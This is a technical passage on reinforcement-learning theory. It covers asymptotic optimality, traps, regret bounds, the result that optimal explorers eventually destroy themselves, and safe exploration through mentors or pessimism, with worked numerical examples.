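The theorem holds for any countable class of environments and, unlike the BayesExp theorem, puts no condition on how fast the horizon grows. It therefore covers the quadratic discount, for which no deterministic policy is even weakly optimal.

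A random policy can be optimal in mean without being weakly optimal. Suppose a quadratic agent is in the environment where up gives 1/2 and down gives 1/4. At every step $2^k$, it independently decides with probability $1/k$ to go down until step $2^{k+1}$. The probability that it is going down at step $t$ for this reason goes to zero as $t$ grows, and so does its expected loss. But the sum $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \dots$ is infinite, so with probability 1 the agent makes this decision infinitely often, and each time its average value falls by the same amount. Whether Thompson sampling itself is weakly optimal was an open question in 2016.

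Thompson sampling is not strongly optimal, even in deterministic MDPs where the agent can always return. In a counterexample by Leike and colleagues, the agent normally gets 1/2 per step but must sometimes check whether a two-step path has opened. Turning back after the first step would be worth $\gamma/2$, but the agent has committed to the second step and gets only $\gamma^2/2$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, that is 0.405 instead of 0.45, and this loss recurs forever.

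Exploration can also lower expected discounted reward under the agent's own prior. Suppose one arm of a bandit always gives a reward of 0.99, and exactly one of 1,000 other arms gives 1 while the rest give 0. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a Bayes-optimal agent takes the 0.99. Thompson sampling tries about 500 arms on average before it finds the best one, and gives up nearly all its reward in the meantime to gain 0.01 per step afterward. Leike and colleagues acknowledge a tension between asymptotic optimality, which concerns only the distant future, and discounting, which gives the most weight to the present.

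### Strong optimality with random actions

No random policy was known to be strongly optimal until Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) constructed one in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*. The policy's value approaches the optimum with probability 1 in every computable stochastic environment, provided the agent's horizon is bounded.

The environment in which six downs unlock a reward shows how an agent can avoid the earlier impossibility proof by acting randomly. Suppose an agent with $\gamma = 0.95$ goes down with probability $1/\ln t$ at each late step $t$, independently of its other choices. This probability is 7% at step 1,000,000 and goes to zero, so the agent's value before the reward is unlocked approaches that of always going up. This holds even in the middle of a run of downs, because earlier downs don't make the next one more likely. Around step 1,000,000,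 the probability of six downs in a row is only about one in 7 million. But these probabilities shrink so slowly that their sum over all steps is infinite, so the agent finds the reward with probability 1.

A fixed schedule like this fails if chances to learn come too rarely, for example only at steps 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on. The probabilities $1/\ln t$ at those steps have a finite sum, so the agent may never explore at the right moment. An agent that explores more readily when there is more to learn can avoid this problem.

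The method also depends on the bounded horizon. If an agent at step $t$ must go down $t$ times in a row to reach the reward, as in the quadratic proof, the chance of a complete run at step 1,000,000 is below $10^{-1{,}000{,}000}$. These chances have a finite sum over all steps, so independent random steps no longer guarantee that the agent finds the reward. To explore that far, the agent has to commit to a long burst of exploration, and its value is too low while the burst lasts.

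## Traps, recovery and regret

An agent that explores an environment without traps risks only time. If it enters a trap, it can lose all later reward, and some agents will enter one even when they know exactly what it does.

Suppose that at every step an agent can either take a reward of 1 and fall into a trap where it receives 0 forever, or take 0.1 and face the same choice again. Entering the trap has a value equal to the fraction of the remaining discount weight that falls on the current step, while staying out forever has a value of 0.1.

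| Agent | Value of entering now | Value of staying out | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric, $\gamma = 0.8$ | 0.2 | 0.1 | enters |
| Geometric, $\gamma = 0.95$ | 0.05 | 0.1 | stays out |
| Quadratic, step 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | enters |
| Quadratic, step 10 | 0.091 | 0.1 | stays out |

A geometric agent avoids the trap if $\gamma$ exceeds 0.9. The quadratic agent would avoid it from step 10 onwards, but it enters at step 1. A horizon that grows with age doesn't protect the agent early on, when the horizon is shortest. Starting the step counter at 10 would keep the agent out of this trap. But if the reward for staying out were only 0.01, the counter would have to start at 100, and a geometric agent would need a $\gamma$ above 0.99.

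### Optimal inside the trap

Once the agent is in the trap, every action earns 0, so the agent's own value and the best attainable value are both 0. The quadratic agent therefore acts optimally from step 2 onwards, and asymptotic optimality holds trivially, because the definition compares the agent with the best policy from the history the agent has produced, however bad that history is. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, object that such a comparison never considers whether the other policy would have led to better states.

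Regret does take this into account. It is the expected undiscounted reward that a policy $\pi$ loses over the first $m$ steps, compared with the best policy for those steps:

$$R_m(\pi,\mu) = \max_{\pi'}\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi'}_\mu\!\left[\sum_{t=1}^m r_t\right] - \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_\mu\!\left[\sum_{t=1}^m r_t\right].$$

Both policies start at step 1, and each produces its own history. In the example, the best policy collects 0.1 per step until the last step and then enters the trap, for a total of $0.1(m-1) + 1$. The quadratic agent gets a total of 1, so its regret grows linearly with $m$ and is 99.9 after 1,000 steps. The geometric agent with $\gamma = 0.95$ never enters the trap, and its regret is 0.9 for every $m$. Regret is sublinear if $R_m/m$, the agent's average loss per step, goes to zero.

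If the agent doesn't know where the traps are, no discount can guarantee sublinear regret. In Kosoy's two environments, the action that is safe in one leads to the trap in the other, so every agent has a regret of at least $m/2$ in at least one of them. Plaut and colleagues call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. Any untried action could lead to paradise or disaster, so the agent can't safely ignore it or try it.

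A Bayes-optimal agent resolves the dilemma using its prior, which may be badly wrong. Leike constructs an extreme example, which he calls a dogmatic prior. Given any computable policy, he adds a copy of each candidate environment that behaves identically while the agent follows the policy but gives reward 0 forever once the agent deviates. The copies get 99% of the prior weight, and they keep it as long as the agent follows the policy, because no percept can distinguish a copy from its original. Any deviation is then worth at most 0.01, so the agent follows the policy as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. AIXI can therefore stay in a very poor routine to avoid traps that may not exist, even though every computable environment still has positive weight.

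### From asymptotic optimality to sublinear regret

To rule out traps, Leike assumes that the environment is recoverable:

$$\sup_\pi \left|\, \mathbb{E}^{\pi^*}_\mu\big[V^*_\mu(h_{<t})\big] - \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_\mu\big[V^*_\mu(h_{<t})\big] \right| \to 0 \quad \text{as } t \to \infty,$$

where $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy for the agent's discount. In words, an agent that has followed any other policy until step $t$, and acts optimally from then on, should do almost as well as one that acted optimally throughout.

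Recoverability depends on the discount as well as the environment. Suppose a room gives a reward of 1 per step, and after a wrong turn the agent needs ten steps without reward to walk back. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the best value it can then attain is $0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$, no matter when it makes the wrong turn, so the environment isn't recoverable. Under the quadratic discount, the best value after a wrong turn at step $t$ is $t/(t+10)$, which is 0.5 at step 10 and 0.99 at step 990. Leike notes that every weakly communicating partially observable MDP with finitely many states is recoverable if the horizon grows without limit.

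His theorem also requires that the discount weights be positive and never increase, and that the horizon $H_t(\varepsilon)$ grow more slowly than $t$ for every $\varepsilon$. Geometric and subgeometric discounts meet all three conditions. Under these conditions, a policy that is asymptotically optimal in mean has sublinear regret if the environment is recoverable.

The proof compares the agent with the policy that is best for the first $m$ steps. Let $d_k$ be that policy's expected reward at step $k$ minus the agent's, so the regret is $d_1 + \dots + d_m$.

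1. By recoverability, the best attainable value at a late step $t$ is on average almost the same whichever of the two policies acted before.
2. By asymptotic optimality, the agent's value is close to the best attainable. The benchmark's value can't exceed the best attainable either. From some step $t_0$ onwards, whatever the value of $m$, the benchmark's lead in discounted value is therefore small:
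$$\frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma_k d_k < \varepsilon.$$
3. To turn these discounted sums into a plain sum, multiply the inequality for each $t$ from $t_0$ to $m$ by a suitable number and add them all up, so that every $d_k$ in this range gets a total weight of exactly 1. Dividing by the discount weights requires them to be positive, and the multipliers are non-negative because the weights never increase.
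4. The sums also contain rewards from after step $m$. Their total effect is at most of the order of the horizon at step $m$.

The result is

$$R_m \le \varepsilon m + t_0 + \frac{1+\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\,H_m(\varepsilon).$$

When we divide by $m$, the last two terms go to zero as $m$ grows, which leaves $\varepsilon$. Since $\varepsilon$ can be as small as we like, the loss per step goes to zero. For example, with the subgeometric discount, suppose the inequality in step 2 holds for $\varepsilon = 0.01$ from time step 1,000 onwards. Over a million time steps, the three terms are 10,000, 1,000 and about 9,400, so the agent loses at most about 2% of the maximum total reward.

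It follows that Thompson sampling has sublinear regret in recoverable environments under such a discount. An agent that knows its environment and maximises discounted reward also has sublinear regret under these conditions. This is not obvious, because the regret benchmark uses a different objective.

### What fails without the conditions

Without recoverability, an agent can be optimal by its own standard and still have linear regret, as the quadratic agent in the trap does. This can also happen without a trap. In the MDP where an agent can collect 1 per step or enter a loop that gives rewards of 0, 0 and 4, the geometric agent with $\gamma = 0.7$ never enters the loop and loses an average of 1/3 per step forever. The environment isn't recoverable under this discount because an agent already partway round the loop always has a higher attainable value than one at the start.

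A bandit whose two arms give rewards of 0 and 1 shows why the conditions on the discount are needed. If the discount gives no weight to odd steps, an agent can pull the bad arm at every odd step without lowering its value, and it loses half of all reward. The same happens if the odd steps have positive weights that become negligible relative to those of the even steps, so that the weights keep falling and rising.

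The theorem also fails if the horizon grows too fast. Suppose an agent with the near-harmonic discount pulls the bad arm in bursts that start at steps 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on, each lasting until the step number has doubled. At step 65,536 its value is about 0.08 below the optimum, and this gap roughly halves with each new burst, so the agent is strongly optimal in this bandit. But by the end of every burst, it has lost at least half of the reward it could have collected so far.

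Leike's third condition also excludes the quadratic discount, whose horizon grows in proportion to $t$. He warns that an agent with such a horizon might explore for a fixed fraction of that horizon infinitely often. But the agent is optimal in mean only if these explorations become ever less likely, in which case they add little to its expected regret.

A small change extends the proof to the quadratic discount. Only the first $m$ steps count towards regret, so we can let the benchmark act optimally after step $m$. By recoverability, its later discounted value is at most $\varepsilon$ below the agent's. This replaces the last term of the bound with $2\varepsilon\,\Gamma_{m+1}/\gamma_m$, which equals $2\varepsilon m$ under the quadratic discount. The regret is therefore at most about $t_0 + 3\varepsilon m$, which is sublinear. The same argument works for every power discount, so an agent that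 learns well under Hutter's preferred discount also collects nearly all available reward in the long run, provided it can recover from its early mistakes.

### Learnability as γ approaches 1

Kosoy's learning-theoretic work uses a different limit. Instead of following one agent as it ages, it considers a family of policies $\pi_\gamma$, one for each geometric discount, and lets $\gamma$ approach 1. A class of environments is learnable if some such family satisfies

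$$\lim_{\gamma\to 1}\big[V^*_{\mu,\gamma} - V^{\pi_\gamma}_{\mu,\gamma}\big] = 0 \quad \text{for every environment } \mu \text{ in the class},$$

where both values are normalised and taken at step 1. The difference is a discounted form of regret. Because it starts at step 1, an agent can't escape it by entering a trap.

A bandit is learnable if one arm always gives a reward of 0.6 and the other gives either always 0 or always 1. The agent tries the unknown arm once, which reduces its normalized discounted return by at most $0.6(1-\gamma)$, or 0.006 at $\gamma = 0.99$. More generally, as $\gamma$ increases, an agent can explore for longer while exploration takes up a smaller share of its total discount weight.

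If a countable class of environments is learnable, Bayes-optimal agents learn it under any prior that gives every member positive weight. The reason is the same as for Hutter's theorem on self-optimising policies, except that average regret under the prior replaces average loss at a late step.

An agent with $\gamma$ close to 1 avoids traps it knows about, such as taking a reward of 1 now instead of 0.1 for ever, but it can still fall into unknown ones. For every $\gamma$, the agent loses at least half of the maximum value in at least one environment of Kosoy's pair, so its regret can't tend to zero in both as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Any class that contains the pair is therefore unlearnable, including the class of all computable environments.

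A class of environments with traps can still be learnable if the agent can find out about the traps safely. For example, if the agent saw a sign before its first choice showing which action was safe, a policy that followed the sign would have no regret.

### Curiosity killed the cat

Avoiding traps conflicts with asymptotic optimality in the class of all computable environments. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove that a strongly asymptotically optimal agent eventually causes any given event, such as its own destruction, unless the event becomes inaccessible.

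The main assumption is that the true environment contains no heaven, meaning that the agent's value never comes arbitrarily close to 1, the value of receiving the maximum reward for ever. The proof first shows that the agent must try every action infinitely often in any situation that keeps recurring. Suppose it takes some action only five times in such a situation. There is a computable environment that behaves exactly like the true one until the action is taken a sixth time, and then gives reward 1 for ever. The agent behaves the same way in both environments, so in the second its value stays below 1, although it could reach 1 by taking the action once more. A strongly optimal agent can't make this mistake, so it can't stop after five tries or any other finite number.

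The same argument extends to longer sequences. Once the agent takes the first action infinitely often, it is infinitely often one step away from completing a two-step sequence that might lead to heaven, and so on for any length. Even with a short horizon, such as that given by $\gamma = 0.95$, a strongly optimal agent therefore eventually completes a 1,000-step sequence, because just before the last step heaven might be one step away.

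If one of these sequences has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent's chance of surviving is at most about 0.00004 after 1,000 attempts and zero after infinitely many. The agent escapes this only if it stops getting recognisable opportunities to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the loss of these opportunities incapacitation, because an agent that acts in the real world normally has them. They don't define destruction, because the theorem covers every event. For weakly optimal agents, they prove a similar result about opportunities that take up a positive fraction of all steps.

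The theorem gives no time limit, and an agent that explores rarely may survive for a very long time. An event can also become unreachable without harming the agent. Cohen and colleagues grant that, under some definitions of destruction, an agent could become unable to reach destruction for reasons that have little to do with incapacitation. Strongly optimal agents also may not exist under every discount. The known one, Inq, needs a bounded horizon, and Cohen and colleagues left open in 2019 whether any agent with an unbounded horizon can be strongly optimal.

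The result still changes how to judge AIXI, which is not asymptotically optimal because it stops exploring. Cohen, Catt and Hutter argue that stopping seems reasonable if exploring everything is fatal.

### Leaving exploration to a mentor

They propose an agent called Mentee, which never explores by itself. It normally maximises expected discounted reward under its current beliefs, but sometimes defers to a mentor, who chooses the action. The more it expects to learn from watching the mentor, the more likely it is to defer. Because its prior contains only finite uncertainty, it has only a finite amount to learn, and the probability of deferring goes to zero. In the long run, its value is at least as high as the mentor's would be from the same history.

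This guarantee requires a bounded horizon, so it covers geometric but not power discounting. It also has the same weakness as asymptotic optimality. It can still hold after Mentee falls into a trap while exploiting its beliefs, because the mentor would do no better from there. Cohen and colleagues say that only the exploration is safe.

Mentee was tested on a 10-by-10 grid where some cells gave a reward and others were traps with a penalty of 30 per step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee scored higher on average than BayesExp, Inq, Thompson sampling and its own mentor, and it deferred to the mentor on about 7% of steps. The planner looked only six steps ahead, which covers about 6% of the discount weight at $\gamma = 0.99$. That was enough for these traps because their full penalty begins at once, but a trap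 that gave high rewards for the first six steps would have been a harder test.

Kosoy's delegative agent gets a stronger guarantee in a narrower setting. If the environment is an MDP with finitely many states and the agent has a finite set of hypotheses, the agent's regret goes to zero as $\gamma$ approaches 1, even measured against the optimal policy. The mentor may act poorly, as long as it never takes an unsafe action and sometimes takes the best one.

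Plaut and colleagues extend this approach to infinitely many states, where the agent may never see the same state twice. They assume the mentor's action in one state is also nearly right in similar states. The agent asks for help before taking an action it has never seen the mentor take in a similar state. Otherwise it asks only occasionally.

One paper measures regret against a mentor that starts from the same state as the agent and then follows its own path. The proof splits this regret into the loss from acting worse than the mentor would in the agent's own states and the loss from ending up in worse states. Inside a trap, the first part is zero and the whole loss is in the second, which asymptotic optimality would not count.

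Both the regret and the number of questions over $T$ steps are of order

$$T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)},$$

where $n$ is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this is about 3% of a million steps for $n = 1$ but 53% for $n = 10$. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, partly because it needs a perfect measure of similarity between states. They use no discount, but the agent must know $T$ in advance, which amounts to assuming a known finite lifetime.

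### Caution and its price

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) combines safe mentors with pessimism. Its agent, a variant of AIXI, learns to expect high rewards and then avoids novel situations where it can't rule out low ones. It uses its mentors less and less often, yet has low regret compared with the best of them. Optimistic agents instead seek out whatever might be better, which makes them vulnerable to traps.

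A capable mentor may be unavailable or too expensive. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) considers an agent that has no mentor and can only abstain when an input looks unfamiliar. The setting is a bandit where a single mistake can be arbitrarily harmful. An agent that always begins by exploring can have infinite expected regret. A cautious agent can achieve sublinear regret if the inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution, but not if every input is far from anything familiar, because it then has no safe way to start learning.

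Caution also reduces reward when the world is safe. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) compares a Bayesian agent with one that assigns no probability to whether its world is safe or risky and plans for the worse case. In mostly risky worlds, the two behaved almost identically if the Bayesian agent's prior was correct. In a relatively safe setting, the pessimistic agent had much higher regret.

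Suppose one action always gives a reward of 0.1, and another gives 1 for ever in safe worlds but leads to a trap with reward 0 in risky ones. If 95% of worlds are risky, the second action is worth 0.05 on average, and the Bayesian and pessimistic agents both choose the first. If only 5% are risky, the second action is worth 0.95 on average, and the Bayesian agent chooses it, while the pessimist still chooses the first.

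Discounting can also distort a measure of danger. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) studies robots that learn without anyone returning them to a starting position. It proposes a shield that lets the robot carry out its chosen action only if the estimated discounted probability of returning is above a threshold. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a certain return that takes 100 steps scores $0.99^{99} \approx 0.37$, the same as a 37% chance of returning at the next step and no chance after that. A slow but certain recovery can therefore get the same score as a likely trap.
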